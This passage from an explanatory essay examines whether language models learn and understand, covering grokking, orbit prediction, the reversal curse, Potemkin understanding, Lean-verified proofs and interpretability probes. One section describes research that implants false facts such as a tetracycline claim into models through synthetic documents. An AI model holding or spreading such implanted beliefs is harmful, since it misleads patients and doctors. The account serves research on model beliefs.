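| New representations | No, it has only the volume | Hardly, since people supplied the terms |
| Use for new purposes | No | No, it only scores positions |
| A causal model | No | Only the rules of the game, which Samuel wrote |

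The last criterion is the one that Judea Pearl cares about most. In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl (2021) contrasts fitting data with interpreting it. People who only fit data trust that the secret of good decisions lies in the data. Those who interpret it use data, together with a model of the process that produced it, to find out about the world. His ladder of causation has three levels, which the pneumonia records described earlier can illustrate:

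- **Association.** How likely is a patient with asthma to die? A model that fits the records can answer this.
- **Intervention.** What would happen if the hospital stopped treating asthmatics more aggressively?
- **Counterfactual.** Would this particular asthmatic, who survived, have died without that treatment?

Researchers can't answer the second question from records of asthma and death alone. The records would look the same whether asthma protected patients or the treatment did, so even a model that fits them perfectly wouldn't show which one did. Pearl compares finding causal structure without a causal model to looking for a needle in a haystack when you have never seen a needle. He concludes that researchers should supply causal models and combine them with data.

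Pearl's argument is a good one about tables of records, but text is a different kind of data. Medical journals report trials in which doctors did intervene, and textbooks explain what caused the results. A language model that fits such text is fitting the work of people who have already interpreted the data. It may have picked up their causal models or only their phrases, and we can't tell which from Pearl's argument.

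### The rule and the result

The usual reply to the tuning objection is that the update rule describes how a network acquired something but not what it acquired. An examiner given a complete account of how the connections between a medical student's nerve cells grew stronger could not tell from it whether she knew why tetracycline stains teeth. Beckmann and Queloz similarly argue that knowing a model's objective is to predict the next token tells us little about how it does so.

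I accept that reply as showing that "only tuning" is a bad reason to deny that a network has learned, but it gives no reason to think that any particular network has. The rule also affects the result, because training keeps whatever reduces the loss. If a table of memorised answers and a general method fit the examples equally well, the loss on those examples gives no reason to prefer the method. Researchers have studied one case in which a network started with memorised answers and ended with a general method.

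### From memorising to adding

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers start again at 0 after 96, like the hours on a clock. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In one run, a network trained on half of the division table was almost perfectly accurate on that half within 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million steps to do as well on the other half. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered the effect after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

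The same procedure failed for x³ + xy² + y. The network never generalised within the steps allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table. It memorised its examples without finding a pattern in them, so the critics' description of training is about right in this case.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the inner workings of a network that did generalise, to find out what had changed in it. They had trained it to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They found that it placed the numbers around a circle and added them by adding angles.

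The method is easier to follow with modulus 7, where 3 + 5 = 8, which is one more than 7, so the answer is 1. Each number a becomes an angle, 2πa/7, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. To add the angles A and B for the two inputs, it uses identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

The network then gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(2π(3 + 5 − c)/7). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens only at c = 1. The network can repeat the calculation with the angles doubled and add the scores.

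| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once around the circle | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Twice around the circle | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The second row widens the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. A wider lead matters more with modulus 113, where going once around the circle would give the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies.

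A lookup table for addition modulo 7 would need 49 entries. If it held only the 15 that a network might see in training, it would have no answer for the other 34, because an entry for 2 + 6 contains no information about 3 + 5. On the circle, both sums end at the same angle, so a change that corrects one helps with the other.

Nanda and colleagues checked that the network worked this way by removing parts of its output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had been making the network's predictions worse.

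They also used the five frequencies to examine earlier stages of training. In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its examples without using the circle. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the circle formed, while accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. Then the memorised answers faded, and accuracy on unseen pairs suddenly rose. A critic testing the network at pass 9,000 would have called it a lookup table, although most of the method had already formed.

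Weight decay, an addition to the update rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, pushed the network towards the circle. Memorising thousands of separate sums takes larger weights than the circle does, so once both fit the training data, shrinking the weights favours the circle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that this account of two competing mechanisms correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when further training uses too little data. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without weight decay or some similar restraint, but it can't be the only cause, because Power and colleagues' network generalised in a million-step run with it turned off.

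A sudden, late improvement on unseen cases is poor evidence of understanding by itself. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found the same delayed improvement in linear regression, which nobody credits with understanding. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay in networks trained on images and removed it from networks trained on arithmetic. The evidence in Nanda and colleagues' study comes from the method they found inside the network.

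There is still some debate about how to describe that method. Other networks trained on the same task combine their inputs differently, and researchers have nicknamed the two designs "clocks" and "pizzas". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

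By the criteria above, the network did better than Samuel's program, because nobody gave it the circle. But it can use the circle only to add modulo 113. It can't subtract, describe its method or detect when addition is the wrong operation, so it has learned a method but very little about arithmetic.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict unseen cases almost perfectly without acquiring the theory that a scientist would use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would go next. On solar systems it had not seen, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

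Johannes Kepler could predict orbits too, because he had found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that grows with the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them, and the same law applies to tides and falling apples. To test whether the model was closer to Kepler or Newton, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a few examples of a new task and examined its predictions for the rest. A model that already represents masses, distances and speeds should need few examples to predict forces.

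The model did badly. Researchers took its predictions of the force for five samples of solar systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit each set. The program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which doesn't include distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses and positions, the same program found Newton's law from its predictions all five times, so the search was not at fault.

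Vafa and colleagues found something similar with models like Othello-GPT. They trained models to predict moves and then had them reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructed boards often had errors, but frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The models had kept as much of the board as the original task needed. This still helped on new tasks. After learning to predict moves, a transformer could tell which colour had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights.

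Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had certainly been trained on text about Newton. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with a number attached to ten of the positions, and asked for the missing numbers. They didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. All three models date from the first half of 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones, so we can infer little about current systems from this result.

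Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the orbit model's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the model had to learn which places were close together. It only partly succeeded, and without accurate distances it could not work out a force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues gave their own transformer ordinary coordinates, with noise added so that it learned to recover from its own errors. They then varied how much of the earlier orbit it could use.

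With 100 past positions to work from, the model represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, it represented the force better than the shape, and a simple linear readout of its activations recovered the force with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect. So the first model had learned something after all, namely Kepler's theory. It also predicted more accurately than the second, since a curve through 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force worked out from two. Choosing between the models by accuracy would therefore have meant picking the one without Newton's law.

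This only partly answers the claim that transformers can't learn such laws. The sun had the same mass in all of Liu and colleagues' examples, so their model never had to learn how force depends on mass. Reading the force out of the model also doesn't show whether the model uses it. And the researchers restricted the model to two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs no more. They had therefore supplied part of the theory, much as Samuel supplied his terms, which is roughly what Pearl recommends.

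### Facts that work in only one direction

Language models have shown a similar gap with single facts. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. A model trained on sentences that began with the name could complete them, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, it was no more likely to give the right name than a random one. The researchers found signs of the same failure with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

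The update rule makes this less surprising. Each training step on "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" makes the title more likely after the name, but doesn't directly make the name more likely after the title. The model had learned how to continue a sentence, rather than the fact about the composer and his work that a person would have learned.

Those percentages are for models from 2023. The same models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so they did not lack the general ability to do so. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed this contrast in 2025, in a controlled comparison of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) with learning from the prompt. They also remedied the failure by having a model write out what follows from the training documents, including the reversals, and adding this to the training data. A model is therefore much less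 likely to learn a fact in only one direction if the training text states it in many ways. Asking the question in both directions is still worthwhile for a rare fact that appeared in only one form.

### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Researchers can now study the difference between repeating a sentence and believing it by inserting false facts into a model. Suppose a developer trains a model to state that tetracycline is harmless to children's teeth. If the model has only learned the sentence, it will repeat it when asked about tetracycline and teeth, but still warn parents about the drug in other contexts.

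Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured what they call the depth of such beliefs in three ways. They checked whether the model used the fact to answer related questions several steps away, whether it stood by the fact when challenged or told to examine its own answer, and whether its activations for the fact resembled those for things it already knew. Neither stating the fact in the prompt nor directly editing a few chosen weights produced deep belief by these measures. Training on many machine-written articles, reports and other documents that took the fact for granted often did. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile even after this training, and the researchers could tell them apart from real knowledge from the model's activations.

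Training on documents uses the ordinary update rule, and it produced deep beliefs in some cases and shallow ones in others, depending on the text and on what the model already knew. This is a problem for the view that adjusting weights can never be learning. A model that deeply believed the false claim about tetracycline could also explain a harmful prescription faithfully, just as the pneumonia model could have faithfully explained its predictions about patients with asthma.

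### Learning without changing the weights

If a user types that one litre boils in 5 minutes and two litres in 10, then asks about three, a language model will answer 15. It will also apply an invented rule that can't have been in its training data. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights stay fixed while its activations change, and the software discards the activations afterwards.

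Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, doubts that language models learn in the sense that matters. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they imitate what people say and have no goal in the outside world. He also argued that an animal adjusts when something unexpected happens to it, whereas a model in use does not. Patel replied that models do adjust within a conversation, for example when one notices that its approach to a math problem is failing and switches to another.

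Experiments give Patel some support. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that one layer of a simplified transformer can carry out a step of the update rule on examples in its prompt, using activations in place of weights. Small models they trained on such problems learned to behave almost the same way. Vafa and colleagues define a learning algorithm as a model together with a set of examples, whether the examples change the model's weights or appear in its prompt.

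However, a model can appear to learn from a prompt without doing so. Min and colleagues (2022) gave models examples of a task with randomly chosen labels, and accuracy hardly fell. The models seem to have used the examples to recognise a task they had already learned, regardless of whether the labels were right. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that larger models behaved differently. When the researchers swapped the labels, these models often followed the swapped labels, contrary to what they had learned in training.

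This is learning by Simon's definition, and also by Scott's while the text stays in the prompt, because the model can retrieve and use it. Sutton requires a lasting change that comes from experience, which a model with fixed weights doesn't have unless the software saves notes and feeds them back in. For example, if a doctor tells a model that the bacteria in her hospital resist tetracycline, its next recommendation may change, and so may the reason it gives. But if she starts a new conversation the next morning without saved notes, the model won't have that information.

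## Checking whether a system can use what it explains

Language models learn from text that contains correct explanations of almost every common concept. Textbooks and encyclopedias define a haiku or a Nash equilibrium thousands of times in much the same words, and training makes a model more likely to produce those words when someone asks for a definition. The model can therefore define a concept correctly without being able to do anything else with it, so testers learn much less about it from a correct definition than they would from a wrong one.

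Answers about new examples are harder to copy. If a teacher writes a new poem and asks whether it is a haiku, no book will contain the answer. Such tasks require the abilities on Hills's list that involve a similar case.

### Define first, then use

To check whether a model understands what a contraindication is, a doctor can ask it to define the term and then give it three kinds of task.

| Task | What the doctor might ask | A correct answer |
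|---|---|---|
| Define | What is a contraindication? | A reason not to give a particular patient a treatment |
| Classify | A boy of six has a mild infection. Is his age a contraindication to tetracycline? | Yes, because his permanent teeth are still forming |
| Generate | Describe an adult with a contraindication to tetracycline | A woman late in pregnancy |
| Edit | Change one detail of the boy's case to remove the contraindication | Make him fifteen |

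She then counts the mistakes on the last three tasks only for concepts that the model defined correctly, because she wants to find mistakes that she couldn't detect from the definitions. A model that confused contraindications with side effects would fail these tasks too, but its definition would already have given her a reason to distrust it.

A model that guessed between yes and no would classify half the examples correctly, so the classification score is double the share of wrong answers. Perfect performance scores 0 and guessing scores 1. A model that misclassified 27 examples out of 100 would score 0.54.

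### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ran this test on seven models. The 32 concepts they chose were 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 game theory concepts (such as Pareto optimality) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). To keep the literary examples out of the models' training data, they wrote some themselves and took others from recent poetry competitions. Economics PhD students supplied the games. For the biases, psychologists judged 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

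The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They did much worse at using the concepts they had defined, as the table shows.

| Model | Classify (doubled) | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
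| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The first column shows double the error rate, so an overall score of 0.55 means that the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. The other two columns show the share of wrong answers without doubling.

In one of the failures, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when Mancoridis and colleagues asked it for text in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, and when they asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly answered that they did not. Someone who did not know what a rhyme was might have written those lines, but would be unlikely to get the other two answers right. The researchers call such a failure a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, which were elaborate façades with nothing behind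 them.

GPT-4o's last answer suggests that it had conflicting ideas of a rhyme, rather than one wrong idea that it applied consistently. To see how common this was, the researchers had models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked the same models in separate queries whether each one was an example. On the doubled scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64 for disagreeing with itself, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. Yet DeepSeek-R1 got about half of its edits wrong, so a model can agree with itself almost every time and still misapply a concept.

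The researchers also ran an automated test, in which a model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded its own answers. Claude, for example, correctly identified people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then wrote a question asking how two people are related if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather, and answered that they are third cousins. This is right, since their nearest shared ancestors are the brothers' parents, who are their great-great-grandparents. But when Claude graded the answer, it did not mark it correct.

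Disagreements of this kind averaged 0.62 on the doubled scale. Mancoridis and colleagues call that figure a lower bound, because a model may also approve its own mistakes. But the true rate could also be lower, because they asked the models to add a subtle error to some answers and expected them to mark those answers wrong. A model that failed to add an error and then rightly marked the answer correct would have counted as misunderstanding the concept.

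### Why exams work for people

People tend to get a concept wrong in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define it that way and make the same mistake in every haiku he writes. An examiner can therefore rule out the usual misunderstandings with a handful of questions.

Mancoridis and colleagues make this argument precise. Let H be the set of all the ways people sort examples of a concept, including the correct way. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that a person sorting in one of these ways can answer correctly only by sorting every example correctly. Let M be the set of ways language models sort examples. If M contains a way that is not in H, a model could answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. The keystone therefore works for models only if they make no mistakes that people don't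 make, though they need not make all the mistakes that people do.

A model that scores 95% on a sample of professional exam questions should score about 95% on more questions of the same kind. But we can infer that it will treat patients as well as a doctor with the same score only if we assume that its misunderstandings resemble a doctor's. Similarly, the orbit model's accurate predictions did not carry over to forces.

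Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone than a definition alone. They required a model to classify several examples correctly as well, then tested whether it could answer ten more questions about using the concept. The extra requirement improved the results only modestly. But if a model has to get all ten right, the bar is high, since a model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time will get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

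### How much weight the failure rates can bear

The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it, but Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to a comparison group of people. They relied on selected mistakes that they thought no one who understood the concept would make. This is convincing for rhymes but much less convincing for game theory. One game-theory task was to fill a three-by-three table of payoffs so that it had an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating a number. Plenty of students who can define Pareto optimality would get this wrong. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game-theory generation task, but this may be as much because the tasks were hard as because the models didn't understand the concepts.

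There are also doubts about the scoring. The researchers graded the definitions themselves, and any leniency would have caused ordinary errors to be counted as potemkins. Claude 3.5's results for psychological biases are also odd. It made no mistakes in writing and editing examples, but scored 0.62 at classifying the Reddit posts. Three psychologists had judged each post, and a model that disagreed with the majority was marked wrong even if it agreed with the third. It seems more likely that the posts were ambiguous than that Claude could illustrate the biases but not recognise them.

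The generation scores rest on one response per model for each concept, even though models are sensitive to the wording of a request. Many requests also included unrelated conditions. For example, a model might have to illustrate a literary technique with a passage about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity". A single failure doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the technique or lost track of the instructions. Repeating the request in other words, without the extra conditions, would help show which.

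All seven models came out in 2024 or early 2025, and their makers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. The failure rates therefore don't show how a model from late 2026 will perform. The researchers have published their data, so anyone can run the test on a current model, preferably with new examples in case the old ones are in its training data.

### People who think they can explain a zipper

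People often overestimate how well they can explain things. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. After trying to write out in detail how the devices worked, the participants consistently rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Mills and Keil (2004) point out in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately.

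People use zippers every day without being able to explain them. This is almost the reverse of a potemkin, in which a model explains something it cannot use, as GPT-4o did with a rhyme scheme. A person who tries to explain a zipper has to work from what he knows and soon notices the gaps, but a model can draw on the many explanations in its training text. Asking for an explanation is therefore a better test of a person's understanding than of a model's.

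The zipper experiment gives Mancoridis and colleagues only partial support, because it does not show that people who can explain a concept can always use it. It is more directly a warning to people who read the model's reply. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that people's sense of understanding often does not match their actual understanding, possibly even among scientists. A doctor who finds a model's account of tetracycline satisfying still has to test the model on a new case, because her satisfaction does not show whether the model can use what it explained.

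### Proofs that a computer has checked

A mathematical proof gives reasons for a theorem, and a computer can check every step. Lean, a programming language designed for this, requires the theorem and the proof to be written with nothing left unstated. If the proof compiles without gaps or added assumptions, the theorem as written in Lean is true. A proof that compiles is also good evidence that the model can use the definitions involved, because a proof that misapplies a definition will not compile, although the model may need many attempts to produce one that does.

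The largest current example is a set of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company announced on 6 October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and that the 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version in late November.

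For the other results, readers have only the written proofs. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

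A successful check may not even apply to the proof that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a wrong proof and asked it to put that proof into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The wrong proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, while the original equals 1. The model found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which neither part can be negative when x is at least −1, and wrote a valid Lean proof from it. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the written proof was right.

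The check covers only the code, so a model can pass it by departing from the written argument, and must do so if that argument can't be repaired. Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI had published the proof in September with a Lean version. At one point the paper claims to control a function using four extra derivatives of another, but the Lean code needs five and so proves something weaker. At another, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument.

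Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the theorem is true, but mathematicians still have to check the paper as they would any other.

Neither version has to describe how the model found the result. A mathematician may try a hundred special cases before spotting a pattern, then publish a proof that mentions none of them. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's description of the separate stages behind ten earlier results. The model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then put each argument into Lean. OpenAI also released the model's narration of its thinking, but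 a Lean check can't show whether that narration is true.

Outsiders have even less to compare for the October manuscripts. OpenAI released abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families. It did not publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so nobody outside the company can repeat the runs. Several mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the problems itself, and OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. The best-known claims, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science, were unconfirmed when the manuscripts came out, and the independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

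A proof can also be correct but explain nothing to its readers. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. If its proof is right, he now knows the result holds but is no closer to knowing why.

### What a pass or a failure shows

A model that passes the define-then-use test can apply the concept in cases like those in the test. The doctor can expect it to apply the concept more widely if her examples were new, varied and similar to the patients she sees. But passing doesn't show that the model's explanation of any particular decision is faithful.

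If the model defines contraindications correctly and then misjudges a patient, the doctor should reword the question and remove any conditions that have nothing to do with the concept. If the mistake disappears, the wording probably caused it, though she now knows that the model's answers depend on wording. If the mistake persists, she has a good reason not to rely on the model for that concept, even if it explains the concept well. She can at least allow for a consistent mistake, such as treating everyone under eighteen as too young for tetracycline, but if the mistakes follow no pattern, she has to check every answer.

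## Looking inside the model for a grasp of the domain

A model may answer correctly about tetracycline because it connects the drug with growing teeth, or because it uses a shortcut that happens to give the right answer in the cases the doctor has tried. Researchers with access to the model's activations can look for the connection. They first find a candidate feature and check that it responds to what it is thought to represent and to little else. Then they change the feature to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected, and trace how the feature combines with others to produce an answer.

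### Finding the Golden Gate Bridge

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, searched for features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Single neurons (the numbers in a layer) are hard to label because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers assumed that the model represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and that it can represent more concepts than it has neurons.

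To find the patterns, they trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on activations from the middle of the model. It rewrites each list of activations x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern, each f is the strength of that pattern in x, and b is a constant. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides, plus a penalty that grows with the strengths. The penalty discourages the autoencoder from using a little of every pattern for every token. The largest version had about 34 million patterns but used fewer than 300 for the average token. The sums accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

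The researchers didn't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, so they had to work out what each pattern stood for. One was strongest in passages that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. To check whether it stood for the bridge, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 passages in which the pattern appeared, from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (a clean match). The passages with the strongest activations matched well, while those with weaker activations often concerned other bridges or other San Francisco landmarks.

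*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by this rating, the median passage in which the feature appears is irrelevant to the bridge, and compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". The criticism is fair, since the label describes only the feature's strongest activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* defends the label on the grounds that these activations affect the model's behaviour most.

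It is harder to check that the feature activates whenever the bridge is mentioned, because nobody can list every way of mentioning it. The 2026 edition of *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a basic check using the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every language tested, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

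Next, the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum while the model ran. Claude normally answered questions about its physical form by saying that it had none. With the feature fixed, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the feature plays a causal role in the model and is not just a correlate. But no ordinary text makes the feature that strong. The experiment shows that the feature can change the output, but it is weaker evidence of how far the model relies on the feature when a tourist asks for directions. A better test would be to remove the feature while the model processes passages about the bridge, and check whether it can still answer questions about them.

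Another feature in the same model is better evidence of a grasp of a domain. It responded to a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in a Python program but not to the same typo in English prose, so it was not a general feature for typos. It was not specific to Python either, since it responded to similar mistakes in C and Scheme. It also responded to division by zero, and these errors have no wording in common. When the researchers gave the model a correct program and fixed the feature at three times its maximum, the model produced an error message.

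### What a probe can read

Researchers who already know which property they are looking for can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts that property from the model's activations. A medical model's activations very likely carry some trace of a patient's age, since the age is in the description. As with a feature, finding it there doesn't show that the diagnosis depends on it.

A powerful probe may even compute something that the model never computed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, raises this worry about the Othello network described earlier, which learned to predict legal moves without being given the board. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board from activations that only recorded the moves.

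The original study, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), controlled for this by training the same probes on a network with random weights. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate across the network's eight layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on randomly generated legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

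A probe that called every square empty would be wrong 47% of the time. Probes on the random network did better than that, so even its activations carry a good deal of information about the moves. The test is therefore how much better the probes do on the trained networks. The nonlinear probe did far better on them, but the linear one improved only a little, so the nonlinear probe may have been working out the board from the moves itself.

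*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed that doubt. It showed that even a linear probe, which has little capacity to compute the board itself, could read the board when the discs were labelled relative to the player about to move.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) added a stricter comparison. In Othello, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs. Some of the board can be predicted from who played on each square and how long ago, without working out any flips, so only accuracy beyond that level is evidence that the model follows the flips. By this comparison, the evidence for an internal board was strongest when the discs had the relative labels.

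The best evidence that the network uses the board is still the experiment described earlier, in which its moves followed an edited board. To make the edit last, Li and colleagues had to repeat it in each later layer, because those layers drew on earlier activations that still encoded the old board.

### A board computed by local rules

The network seems to work out the board using many narrow rules. One might be that if a player has just moved to C4, with an opponent's disc on D4 and the player's own on E4, then the disc on D4 is flipped. A programmer would instead write one general procedure that starts at the new disc, looks along each of the eight directions, and flips the opponent's discs up to the next disc of the player's own.

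*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) searched for such rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from facts about the board. The neurons that test whether a move would trap a line of discs were mostly in the fifth and sixth layers. Some researchers suspect that the entire board computation is a collection of independent rules, although their evidence does not exclude a compact algorithm alongside the rules. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) concludes that the network has an internal board but also uses brittle rules of thumb, so the board explains only part of its behaviour.

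The network could have both an internal board and local rules, because it may use the rules to fill in the board. But the rules affect how much understanding we should grant it. A person who understands trapping could play on a ten-by-ten board, while a network with a separate rule for each small region could not, and it might misjudge one rare arrangement while handling all the others correctly. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, there is better evidence that the network represents the state of the board than that it has learned the principle behind the flips.

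The training data matters too. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an earlier finding by Vafa and colleagues that the network trained on championship games sometimes accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another, although both openings led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it went on to produce were invalid. The network trained on 20 million random games was much more consistent across openings that led to the same board.

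Even in networks trained on random games, the internal board can be unreliable where two positions allow the same next moves, as described earlier. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) offers a reason. The part of training that concerns the next move doesn't directly push the network to track a disc that has no effect on that move. The network still tracks the disc when doing so helps it predict later moves, or when it uses the same tracking mechanism elsewhere. On this account, the network represents the board because that helps it predict moves, and the representation is least reliable where prediction doesn't need it.

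To study the rules rather than the board, Cao and colleagues took games containing an illegal move and trained linear probes to tell legal moves from illegal ones. The probes could also distinguish moves to an occupied square, moves that trapped nothing and moves out of turn. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that the network's first choice is legal in 99.94% of positions, but Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58.

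Cao and colleagues also looked for signs of illegal moves without training a probe, by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Their score ranked a randomly chosen illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Using the activations of one kind of sparse autoencoder raised this to about 75%. They did not alter the activations, so they have shown that the network's internal state differs after an illegal move but not that the network uses the difference.

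### Correct output from tangled parts

Correct behaviour can also come from representations that divide up a subject badly. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull. One skull network came from a website where visitors repeatedly picked the images they liked and the software produced variations on them. The researchers then trained a second network in the ordinary way to draw the same skull.

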